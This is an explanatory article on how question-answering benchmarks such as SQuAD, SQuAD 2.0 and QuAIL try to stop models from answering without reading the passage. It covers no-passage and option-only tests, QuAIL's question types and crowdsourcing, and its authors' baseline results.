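# Question-answering benchmarks designed to resist common-knowledge shortcuts, and how they perform when tested

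## How a model can pass a reading test without reading

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer program, now nearly always a large language model, answers questions about written material. The program receives a text, called the *passage*, and a question about it, and the researchers compare its answer with one that a person wrote or approved. The passage can be a paragraph from an encyclopedia or a whole novel, and the kind of source it comes from (news, fiction, product reviews) is its *domain*. As in a school reading test, the answer is in the passage, so a right answer is evidence that the reader found it there.

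With language models that evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can often produce the right answer with no passage in front of it. How easily this happens depends partly on the form the answers take. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, counted more than 80 new question-answering datasets within two years, and most of the differences in answer format show up on an invented passage of two sentences:

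> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. In 1891 she moved to Paris, because the university in Warsaw did not admit women.

In span selection, the model marks a stretch of the passage, such as "Warsaw" for the question "Where did Marie Curie grow up?" In multiple choice, it picks from a list. The options for "Why did she move to Paris?" might be "to marry", "for her health", "to paint" and "because the university in Warsaw did not admit women". The three wrong options are *distractors*. With four options, the *chance level*, the score expected from random guessing, is 25%. In the free-answer format, the model writes a reply in its own words. The first question above is a *factoid question*, whose answer is a name, date or place. The second is a *non-factoid question*, whose answer is a cause, motive, opinion or explanation. Some datasets also carry a *subjectivity label*, which shows whether a question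 or answer expresses an opinion or a checkable fact.

Each answer format has a drawback. Rogers and her co-authors point out that span selection is easy to score but limits the writer to questions whose answers appear word for word in the text. Multiple choice allows questions about things the text only implies, but it requires plausible wrong answers. Free-form answers allow any question, but nobody quite knows how to score them, since several different answers may be acceptable.

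The usual score for short answers is *F1*, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Warsaw" and the model answers "Warsaw, Poland", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 67. The same answer would score 0 on exact match, which is stricter.

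### Three ways round the passage

A *shortcut* is a way to get the right answer without the reading that the question's writer meant to test. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, define it as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model score well without acquiring the intended knowledge. This definition fits two of the routes below well, but it fits the third, knowing the subject already, rather badly. A model that knows where Marie Curie grew up can answer a question about it without the passage, and it has not exploited any flaw in the data.

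*Parametric knowledge* is what a model retains in its weights from training and can state without being shown a text. The *no-passage test* checks for it by withholding the benchmark's passages and counting how many questions the model still answers correctly. The test is often called "closed-book" because *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares a model answering this way to a student in a closed-book exam. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, gives examples of what a model can and cannot answer without the document. A model could still supply 2030 as the target date for malaria goals, but when asked how many obstacles a particular document listed, it said "many", while the document listed two.

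An *annotation artifact* is a pattern in the data, left by the people who wrote it, that gives away the answer. In the Curie example, the correct option is by far the longest, so a model could pick it without knowing who "she" is. The *option-only test* checks for such artifacts by withholding both the passage and the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes an example from a school science exam, which has no passage but shows the same mechanism. The question was which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the four options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass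 bottle.

The remaining way to pass without reading is to match words in the question with words in the text. Ho and her co-authors give an example from SQuAD, the best-known span-selection dataset. The question, about telling two types of geological fault apart, begins "Finding what helps to determine", and the passage has a sentence beginning "Finding the key bed". A program can match the words and answer "the key bed" without any information about what a fault is. Some newer tests remove the overlap on purpose. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one, NoLiMa, in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. No words match, but the answer depends on knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. The designers removed word overlap by requiring parametric knowledge, and it is hard to avoid both at once.

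### SQuAD, and what a 2018 experiment made of it

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) from 536 articles sampled from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia. Paid crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers, for a total of 107,785 question-answer pairs. To discourage word matching, the researchers disabled copy and paste on the paragraph and kept reminding workers to use their own words. This seems to have helped, since a baseline that looked for overlapping words scored about 20 F1, against 86.8 for people. Still, dates, numbers and proper names made up just over half of the answers, so SQuAD is largely a factoid dataset, and it covers a single domain, which the 2020 paper introducing the QuAIL benchmark later criticized in datasets like it.

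Two years later, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested how much of the input models need to answer the questions in five popular datasets. To remove the question, they replaced it with a random one and kept the passage and its answer together. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. They then trained and tested then-standard models on the altered data. One of the datasets, bAbI, has 20 small tasks that a program generates from templates. With only the passage, models scored at least 50% on 14 of these tasks. On one task, the score was 91% with only the question and 93% with the full input. The results for the other four datasets follow.

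| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What (news, missing person) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN (news, names replaced by placeholders) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test held up poorly. Each item gives 20 sentences from a story and blanks out a word in the next sentence, with ten candidates to choose from. For verbs, models did better without the story than with it, presumably because the sentence's grammar largely determines the answer. SQuAD held up best, and Kaushik and Lipton called it unusually carefully designed.

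That verdict was fair in 2018 but is now outdated. The model tested on SQuAD could only select words from the passage, and it predates language models trained on billions of words of general text. Its question-only score of 4 showed that it could rarely pick the right span from random words, but the test did not cover models that had been trained on the source text.

### Why Wikipedia passages are exposed

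Some later models were trained on the text from which a benchmark's passages were taken. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports a search of the model's training data for overlaps with its test sets. The search flagged more than 90% of the examples in the second version of SQuAD. When the researchers inspected the overlaps by hand, they found the passages in the training data but not the question-answer pairs. They concluded that the model gained only background information and could not memorize the answer to a specific question. That might be reassuring for a question about an author's motive, but the answer to a factoid question is part of the background information. A model that has learned from the article that Curie grew up in Warsaw can answer a question about where she grew up, however it is worded.

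How much a model can recall varies a good deal with the set-up. For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same text, mostly Wikipedia in the smaller runs, but replaced the names of people, places and organizations with placeholders for one model in each pair. On SQuAD without the passage, the ordinary models got between 11% and 40% right and their counterparts under 2%. Some of that gap arises because the researchers put placeholders into the test questions too, and a model cannot recall facts about someone identified only as "PERSON1". With the passage, the largest ordinary model reached 50.5% and its counterpart 53.9%, although the ordinary model could get 39.7% without reading it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that ordinary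 accuracy on SQuAD cannot determine whether a correct answer came from the supplied text or from parametric knowledge.

*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reported lower scores, with four open models of the OLMo family reaching only 2% to 6% on the original SQuAD without the passage. Those models were given only a prompt, which let them call a question unanswerable, whereas Cohen's team had first trained theirs on SQuAD's training questions. This probably explains much of the difference. A dataset's no-passage score therefore depends on the model and the procedure. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested models of increasing size trained on the same known collection of web text, and their no-passage accuracy on SQuAD rose with size. Adding a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest model and by 2.6 for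 the largest. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, gave exactly the reference answer to 41% of questions in HotpotQA, another Wikipedia-based dataset, without a passage.

In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) report that systems also score significantly above chance on multiple-choice tests when given only part of the passage or none of it.

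### What a partial-input test can prove

The no-passage and option-only tests are what researchers call partial-input baselines, which withhold something the task supposedly needs and measure the effect on the score. A high score does not necessarily mean that the model cheats, nor does a low one necessarily mean that the dataset is sound.

*MGAL* reports average accuracy of 73% with the document and 31% without it. If the models also got all of those 31 points with the document, they needed it for 42 of the 73 points. If the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, they needed it for 69, because the sets must share at least 4 points (73 and 31 add up to 104). The true figure is presumably nearer 42, since a model that knows a fact should rarely get it wrong when a document confirms it. But even on the shared questions, the model may have taken its answer from the document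 when it had one.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models skip context when they could answer without it. They used a related task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. On the standard dataset, SNLI, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 70% right, and one that saw both sentences got 91%. The researchers picked examples that a partial-input or very crude model had already solved, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model relying on the hypothesis would have kept the old label. In five of the six kinds of change, the full model gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time. For pairs that went from "neither" to "entails",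 it did so only 42% of the time, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result, but the model mostly used information it could have skipped.

A model that scores well without seeing the question may be working out what the question was, rather than using a superficial shortcut such as picking the longest option. In Balepur's experiments, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the science-exam questions from the options alone. The models' written reasoning often showed them guessing the missing question and then answering it. When this led to the right option, the guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it led to a wrong one. Written reasoning is, however, imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer.

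A low score from a model that sees only part of the input can also mislead, because the dataset may still contain shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset by copying each inference example three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing the premise with the label itself. A model that sees only the hypothesis faces three identical inputs with three different answers and cannot beat chance, while a model that also sees the premise can read off the label. The dataset passes the partial-input test even though it is worthless. They found a milder version of this problem in real data. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, though no person could use the word "camera" to tell whether a boy is crying.

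Benchmark developers commonly remove questions that models can answer without the passage. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, tested three models on all 1,604 questions without the files and dropped 190 that the models could answer anyway. This is sensible, but as the paper acknowledges, it guarantees that those three models will score low without the files on the remaining 1,414 questions. That low score doesn't show whether the questions require understanding or can be answered by matching words.

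### Questions with no answer in the passage

Another defence is to include *unanswerable questions*, which the passage gives no means of answering and to which the right response is to say so. The original SQuAD had practically none, so a model could assume that an answer was there and pick whichever span looked most related. To remove that assumption, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. Each question had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question is what a 1937 treaty was called, but the paragraph doesn't name the treaty and does mention the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

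The strongest system tested scored 86 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, which had only answerable questions, and 66 on SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable ones. People scored about 90 on both. The 66 is worse than it sounds, because abstaining earns full marks on unanswerable questions, and a program that abstained on everything would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both systems and people, exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the question was written to suggest.

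Without the passage, the OLMo models scored 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, roughly ten to twenty times their score on the original SQuAD. This is because about half the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 test are unanswerable, and the prompt offered "unanswerable" as a reply, which is a reasonable choice when there is no passage. Anyone comparing no-passage scores across datasets should first check what a model would score by giving the same answer to every question.

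Unanswerable questions do penalize some reliance on parametric knowledge. In another SQuAD 2.0 item, the passage mentions a 2011 study of the plague bacterium *Y. pestis*, and the question is who discovered the bacterium. A well-trained model may have learned that it was Alexandre Yersin, but the passage doesn't name him, so the scoring counts "Yersin" as wrong. Whether that answer is a failure of reading or a helpful response to a badly posed question depends on whether the instructions told the model to use only the passage.

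Newer models still tend to answer questions they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, questions with no known answer, and questions whose answer is missing from the text. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

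## QuAIL: how the dataset was designed and written

In SQuAD 2.0, a question either has its answer in the passage or has no answer. In ordinary reading, people often combine a text with what they already know and settle on the most likely answer. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, give the example of someone shopping for a laptop. The shopper can look up the technical specifications. These don't cover how a face will look on video calls, but a photo of the laptop shows where the camera sits, which allows a decent guess. Nobody can tell how comfortable the keyboard is without typing on it. QuAIL (Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence), the dataset the paper introduced, has all three kinds of question about the same passages, and a model has to tell them apart.

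### Four faults in earlier datasets

Rogers and her three co-authors, all then at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, knew of more than 80 question-answering datasets, at least 40 of them from 2018 and 2019. They thought that every one had at least one of these faults:

1. It drew on a single domain. CoQA, a 2018 dataset of conversations about passages, was a rare exception.
2. It asked for common knowledge. The single domain was most often an encyclopedia, so a typical question might be where Dante was born, and a large language model could have met the answer in training.
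3. It had a built-in assumption about where the answer lies. Span-selection datasets put it in the passage or nowhere, and tests of commonsense knowledge put it outside the passage, so a model never has to decide whether it has enough evidence.
4. It had no labels for question types.

Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster later surveyed 60 English datasets in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021), and their counts support the complaint about encyclopedias, though a little less strongly than the wording above suggests. Wikipedia was by far the most common source, but only 23 of the 60 datasets used it, and eight of those combined it with other sources. They shared the worry about memorized facts and advised future designers to move away from Wikipedia. When they pooled the questions, about 1.5% began with "why", 2% with "when" and 2.3% with "where". First words are a rough guide, since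 a question about a cause can also begin with "what", and the biggest datasets dominate a pooled count, but questions about causes do look scarce.

Rogers and her co-authors considered the missing question-type labels the most widespread of the four faults and the least discussed. Researchers usually collected a dataset first and then labeled a small random sample by hand. In such a sample from NarrativeQA, a dataset about books and film scripts, about 31% of the questions were about people, 24% about descriptions and only 9% about reasons. With one overall score and no labels, a developer can't see which types of question a model gets wrong, and a new model can beat an old one by improving on the common types while getting worse at the rare ones.

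The labels and balancing were also meant to limit annotation artifacts. Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), the group's blog post on the project, gives an example from the inference dataset SNLI. Crowd workers had to write sentences that contradicted a given one, and adding a negation was an easy way to do it, so the word "never" became a strong clue to the label "contradiction". In a dataset made of many equal parts, a habit like this should affect fewer questions, and the affected part should stand out as suspiciously easy. The group claimed only that balancing makes it less likely that one bias affects a large share of the data, not that it guarantees there are no biases.

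### Passages from four domains

QuAIL has 800 passages, 200 from each of four domains. The fiction comes from the e-book site ManyBooks, the political news from Voice of America, the personal stories ("user stories") from the question-and-answer site Quora, and the blog posts from a collection the researchers put together. Each passage is 300 to 350 words, while most datasets of the time used a paragraph or a web snippet. The researchers picked the passages by hand from the beginnings of texts, chapters or sections, so that a reader could follow them without knowing what came before.

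CoQA had already mixed seven kinds of source, from children's stories to science articles. QuAIL also mixes domains, but it asks the same types of question in each one. Text Machine Lab argued that if each kind of text comes with its own kind of question, a model can learn what people tend to ask about each kind and use that as a clue.

The researchers also chose the domains to guard against parametric knowledge, the facts a model learns in training. The news passages, and to some degree the blogs, cover matters that other web pages cover too, so a model could have already learned the facts. The fiction is by recent, little-known writers and the Quora stories are personal, so the researchers assumed that these combinations of characters and events were unique. An earlier dataset, MCTest (2013), had also used invented stories this way. Its 660 children's stories are fictional to ensure that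 the answers must come from the text, according to *NewsQA* (2016).

Because QuAIL has both sorts of passage, researchers can, at least in principle, measure a *pre-training effect*. Pre-training is the general training on large amounts of text that a model goes through before it is adapted to a particular task. To look for its effect, researchers compare the model's score on the news and blog questions with its score on the fiction and Quora questions, since both halves contain the same question types in about the same proportions. If the model does clearly better on news and blogs, some of the difference may come from parametric knowledge.

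This comparison is rough because news and fiction differ in vocabulary, style and difficulty, any of which could create a gap or hide one. The fiction questions were also written by a different procedure from those in the other three domains, so the Quora stories are a fairer counterpart to news and blogs. The stories are "unique" only in the events they describe. ManyBooks and Quora are public websites, so a broad web crawl used to train a later model could include the passages themselves, much as GPT-3's training data contained passages from SQuAD.

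The paper's abstract exists in two versions that differ on this point. In the copy on the research portal of the IT University of Copenhagen, Rogers and colleagues call the text-specific questions "impossible to answer from pretraining data". In the published abstract, they call them "unlikely to be found in pretraining data". The published wording is safer, but it makes a different claim. A question can be absent from the training data and still be easy to answer without the passage because one option is much more plausible than the rest, as in one of the researchers' own sample questions.

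### Nine question types, on one passage

The sample passage comes from "The Bear", a story by Michael E. Shea. Three hunters, Char, Lorfel and Ranur, have just killed a beast in a forest at night. Char asks whether it hurt either of the others. Ranur shows a wounded hand, and Char asks whether the beast clawed or bit him. Ranur says it was a bite, and Char shoots him through the heart with an arrow. The word "werewolf" never appears, but a reader who knows the legend that a werewolf's bite turns people into werewolves will understand why Char shoots him.

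Around this passage Rogers and colleagues print one question of each of their nine types, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Type | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based | Facts | What was the color of the beast's fur? |
| Text-based | Order of events | When did the roar happen? |
| Text-based | Character identity | Who bit Ranur? |
| World knowledge | Causality | Why was there blood? |
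| World knowledge | Properties of characters | What is probably true about the beast's bite? |
| World knowledge | Beliefs of characters | Who was concerned about his companions' injuries? |
| World knowledge | State after the events | After the end of this text, Ranur is: |
| World knowledge | Duration | Ranur probably died: |
| Unanswerable | Unanswerable | What was done with Ranur's body? |

Every question has four options. A person wrote three of them, and the other is always "not enough information", which is correct only for unanswerable questions.

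One text-based question, which should be answerable from the passage alone, is about the color of a beast's fur. The options are brown, black and red. Char stands over "a pile of black fur and red blood", so the answer is black, and "red" is a decent distractor because it occurs in the same sentence. A model can't know the color from parametric knowledge unless the story was in its training data, but a program could find the answer by word matching, looking for "fur" and taking the color next to it.

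The options for the question about the bite are that it is harmless, that it is extremely dangerous and that it helps people. The passage doesn't state the answer, so a reader has to infer it from Char's urgent question, what he does when he hears the reply, and the general knowledge that people do not shoot a companion over a harmless wound. World-knowledge questions are supposed to work this way. But this one is also easy to answer without the passage, since hardly anyone would guess that a beast's bite is harmless or helpful.

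Part of the trouble is that QuAIL requires some parametric knowledge and tries to exclude the rest. The 2021 survey by Rogers and colleagues distinguishes factual knowledge, which the average person may or may not have (Dante was born in Florence), from world knowledge, which nearly everybody has (bananas are yellow). QuAIL's designers wanted to require world knowledge and exclude factual knowledge, but a model with world knowledge will be able to guess some answers without the passage.

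One unanswerable question in QuAIL asks about Ranur's body. The three written options are that the others burned it to avoid spreading disease, left it beside the dead beast, or buried it. The passage stops when Ranur falls, so a model should choose "not enough information". For a question to count as unanswerable, world knowledge must also not favor any of the written options, and this is a matter of judgement. Someone who has read a lot of werewolf stories might well think burning is the most likely.

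The three groups therefore differ in how certain the answer is. In the first, the passage settles it; in the second, the passage and general knowledge together make one answer likely; in the third, neither helps. The boundaries are not sharp. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that causality is a borderline case, since a cause can follow directly from the order of events or require outside knowledge. They classify it as a world-knowledge type in their description of the dataset and in their tests on people, but as a text-based type in the sample passage and in the table of model scores. Comparing group averages therefore requires checking which group includes causality.

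Each passage has 18 questions, two of each type, so ten need world knowledge, six are text-based and two are unanswerable. A model that answered "not enough information" every time would score about 11%, well below the 25% expected by chance, whereas always abstaining scores nearly 50% on SQuAD 2.0. A model that never chose this option and guessed among the other three would score about 30%, slightly above chance.

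The researchers chose the nine question types and the passages together, by trial and error, because crowd workers had to be able to write every type for every passage. It is hard, for example, to write questions about causes or characters for a description of a landscape. This requirement shaped the list of types more than any theory of reading did, and the researchers acknowledge that the list leaves out many kinds of reasoning.

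### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the questions. Each worker read a passage and filled in a form with nine sections, one for each question type. Each section had a description and examples adapted to the domain. For each question, the worker wrote one correct answer and two plausible wrong ones, except for the unanswerable type, where all three had to be plausible and none correct. Two workers filled in the form for each passage, at $2.50 per form. The researchers admitted only workers in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 97%, but found that many were still clearly not native speakers of English.

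With 18 questions for each of 800 passages, QuAIL should have 14,400 questions. The paper gives the total as 15,000, and the project page, Text Machine Lab's *QuAIL*, gives about 14,000. The *Dataset Card for "quail"* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, lists 10,246 training questions and 2,164 validation questions in the published part. The researchers kept a test set hidden. They also meant to withhold the type and domain labels of the training questions, to discourage people from training models on those labels. The sample training question on Hugging Face includes both labels, so they no longer seem to be withheld.

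Workers tended to write factoid questions, whatever type the form asked for. Text Machine Lab attributes this to effort. Given the sentence "John ate a cake", a writer only has to replace the last words to get "What did John eat?" Asking about John's motive, or how long the meal took, requires thinking about the situation and inventing wrong answers that would also fit it. Even with separate sections and examples, the most common error was a factoid question in a section meant for another type. About a quarter of the questions meant to test pronoun reference were simple "who" questions, so the researchers renamed that type "character identity". In many cases, both workers on a passage asked essentially the same question, typically about the cause of its most striking event. The researchers had no remedy for this, because the same event will strike most readers.

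Workers showed the same drift when writing unanswerable questions, which may have left a shortcut in the dataset. In theory a question of any type can lack an answer, but the form did not ask for any particular type, and workers mostly wrote unanswerable questions about facts and characters. A model trained on QuAIL could therefore learn that questions about duration nearly always have an answer, and rule out "not enough information" for them.

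The researchers tried two ways of getting workers to write questions of the right type. For the 200 fiction passages, three computer science students edited the questions by hand after several rounds of training. They corrected the language, checked that exactly one answer was right and rewrote questions of the wrong type. For the other three domains, the form checked each question against a list of 10 to 20 keywords and phrases. A question about the order of events had to contain a word like "before", "after" or "when", and one about a cause had to contain a word like "because" or "reason". The keyword checks were much faster and gave more varied questions, though with more language errors. With the checks in place, fewer workers handed in nonsense or copies of the example questions. Text Machine Lab compares this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave better when they think somebody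 is watching.

### Two accounts of the error rates

To compare the procedures, the researchers checked by hand whether each of 180 questions per procedure had exactly one correct answer and whether it was of the right type. The conference paper and the blog post agree on the first check but contradict each other on the second.

| | Student editing | Keyword checks |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the answers, both accounts | 11.1% | 16.7% |
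| Wrong question type, conference paper | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrong question type, blog post | 6.7% | 11.7% |

The paper's figures are probably right. Rogers and colleagues remark that the crowd workers "actually fared" better on types than the students did, "even after several training sessions", and people don't usually add a comment like that to numbers they have swapped by accident. Both accounts also describe an error that only the students made, in which a quarter of the questions labeled as being about a character's properties were really about causes. The blog post also recommends the keyword checks as comparable in quality, which fits the paper's figures better, because in the post's own figures the keyword checks did worse on both counts. Somebody most likely swapped the two numbers when writing the post, but no published correction settles the matter.

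The answer matters little, because the two figures represent only 12 and 21 questions in a sample of 180. Chance could fairly easily produce a gap of nine, especially since the errors were clustered, with some passages containing a third of them. The gap in answer problems, 20 questions against 30, is about as uncertain.

The share of questions with answer problems matters more than the gap. Most of these questions had more than one correct option, so even a perfect reader would have to guess which one the writer had in mind. If that reader guessed right half the time, the best possible score would be about 92% to 94%. The sample passage may contain such a case. Its opening describes a fight with clashing metal as well as an arrow, and the options for why there was blood include Char having shot something, Char having a sword and Lorfel having an axe.

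The students' mistakes about causes illustrate a wider problem with small teams of writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found in three datasets that models did better when they were also given the identity of each example's writer. The models could recognize the most productive writers, and often did worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. Three students going over all the fiction questions could leave similar traces, which is one reason the researchers came to prefer many workers and automatic checks. A larger pool reduces the influence of each person's habits but doesn't remove it. *Cascading Biases* (2022) reports that some workers rely heavily on mental shortcuts when they write questions, and that models trained to use unreliable shortcuts solve those workers' questions more easily. A keyword check can't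 catch this, since a carelessly written question about a cause is as likely to contain the word "because" as a good one.

### What the type labels can tell

When a question fitted more than one type, the researchers kept the label its writer had intended. A QuAIL label therefore records what the writer meant to ask, not how a model finds the answer, although the paper presents the labels as a way to diagnose a system's "reasoning strategies". The later survey by Rogers and colleagues is more cautious. They write that a model can correctly answer a question about a pronoun without knowing what the pronoun refers to, if the question contains a word that usually goes with the first answer option. On this view, the skill a question requires depends on the whole dataset as well as on the question. A low score on QuAIL's causality questions is therefore good evidence of a weakness (or of bad questions),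 but a high score doesn't show how the model found the answers.

The researchers considered other ways of getting questions and found drawbacks in each. Questions that people type into search engines are natural, but they mostly ask for facts and can't be about a story that nobody has heard of. Writers who see only a summary, as NarrativeQA's did, can't ask about small details. In QuAC, a 2018 dataset, one worker questioned another about a text that only the other could see, but the questioner needed hints from the other worker about what to ask. A model can also be used to reject questions it finds easy. Text Machine Lab thought this promising but said the results would depend on the model used. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to reject easy questions, and BERT did worse on the finished dataset than GPT-2, which it usually beats.

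An alternative is to pay experts to write the questions. *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (2022) describes FairytaleQA, for which education experts wrote 10,580 question-answer pairs about 278 fairy tales, following published frameworks for how children understand stories. That is about 38 questions per story, more than twice as many as QuAIL has per text. But FairytaleQA covers only one domain, and many fairy tales are likely to be in a language model's training data.

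QuAIL includes a small expert-made part, for which a linguist rewrote the crowd workers' 556 questions on 30 of the fiction passages. The linguist used a different strategy for each question type, paraphrasing questions and answers so that they shared fewer words with the passage, and writing distractors that a model relying on word overlap would be likely to pick.

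## QuAIL: what its authors' own tests showed

Rogers and colleagues tested seven systems on 15% of QuAIL, about 240 questions of each type. The best, BERT, got 55.9% right. Newer models do far better than all seven, so the scores are now mainly useful as evidence about the questions.

Two of the seven were crude on purpose. One picked the longest written option eight times out of nine and "not enough information" the ninth time, to match the share of unanswerable questions. It scored 35.6%. The other, which scored 41.8%, used word co-occurrence. For each pair of a question word x and an option word y, it computed

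PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

where P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two within ten words of each other in the passage, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. The result is high when two words appear together more often than their frequencies would predict. The method averaged this over all pairs, chose the option with the highest average, and abstained if every option scored zero. In the werewolf passage, "black" occurs once, beside "fur", while "red" occurs twice but only once near "fur". For the question word "fur", then, "black" gets the higher score, and the method can find the color of the beast without any information about what a color is.

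The two strongest systems were TriAN and BERT. TriAN, from 2018, draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and had won a competition on MCScript, a dataset of stories about daily activities. The researchers trained both systems on QuAIL's training questions. TriAN had to learn from examples what "not enough information" meant, while BERT first classified each question as answerable or not, then chose an answer for the answerable ones.

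| Question type | Longest option | Co-occurrence | TriAN | BERT, 2020 paper | BERT, later reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 35.9 | 57.5 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| Order of events | 36.3 | 42.5 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| Character identity | 32.3 | 48.3 | 53.1 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
| Causality | 46.8 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
| Properties of characters | 35.0 | 33.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| Beliefs of characters | 30.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
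| State after the events | 29.5 | 32.9 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Duration | 33.6 | 37.0 | 56.9 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Unanswerable | 12.2 | 23.3 | 65.0 | 54.2 | 69.1 |
| All questions | 35.6 | 41.8 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.7 |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy is 30% lower on QuAIL than on the most similar existing dataset. This refers to TriAN, which scored 84% on MCScript. But MCScript questions have only two options, so chance is 50%, and some of the 30-point drop comes from the change of format. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score, TriAN still drops a lot, from 68 to about 40.

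### Faults that showed up in the type labels

The longest-option rule did much better than chance on one question type, causality. If length carried no information, the rule would get about 30% of the answerable questions of any type right, and on most types it scored within a few points of that. On causality it scored 46.8%, which means that the longest written option was correct about 53% of the time, against 33% by chance. Text Machine Lab concluded that crowd workers had written long explanations for the correct answers but not for the distractors. Causality was also one of BERT's best types, and the group thought the length bias might have helped BERT too. Without question-type labels, the bias would have added only a couple of points to an overall score, and there would have been little reason to look for it.

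The co-occurrence method, which only counts neighboring words, scored highest on questions about facts and causality. On facts it beat BERT, 57.5% to 55.8%, which Rogers and colleagues called surprising, but the gap is only four of 240 questions. Its lead over chance matters more, because getting over half of the factual questions right shows that word matching is a workable shortcut for many of them.

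In the 2020 paper, the method that did best on unanswerable questions scored 22.1% overall, below chance. It averaged the numerical representations of all the words in the passage and question, did the same for each option, and picked the most similar option. It got 65.9% of the unanswerable questions right but only 5.9% of the character questions. The method mostly chose "not enough information". The researchers' explanation was that the average of 350 words resembles nothing in particular, which happened to put it closest to that option.

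### What changed when the researchers ran BERT again

The figures in the 2020 paper came from a single training run of each system. Training a model like BERT on a new task involves random starting values, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. After publication, Text Machine Lab trained BERT again with eight sets of starting values and with eight ways of dividing the data into training and test questions. It also released a corrected version of the dataset because some passages had lacked questions. Changing the starting values moved scores by 1 to 2 points. Changing the division of the data gave standard deviations of 2 to 5.5 points, and causality, duration and unanswerable questions were the least stable types. The group wrote that its published run had been unlucky on two types and that "we got the wrong impression of its properties."

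The reruns contradicted several of the paper's conclusions. Rogers and colleagues had found that TriAN was better than BERT at questions about the order of events and character identity, which was odd for a system whose main feature was its use of outside knowledge. In the reruns, BERT beat TriAN on all nine question types. In the first run, BERT had averaged 58% on the world-knowledge types and 52% on the text-based ones, which the researchers took as a sign of how much it had learned in pre-training. In the reruns it averaged about 56% and 60%, so it did better on the text-based types. The co-occurrence method also lost its lead on questions about facts. The researchers reran only BERT, so the comparison with TriAN still rests on one TriAN run.

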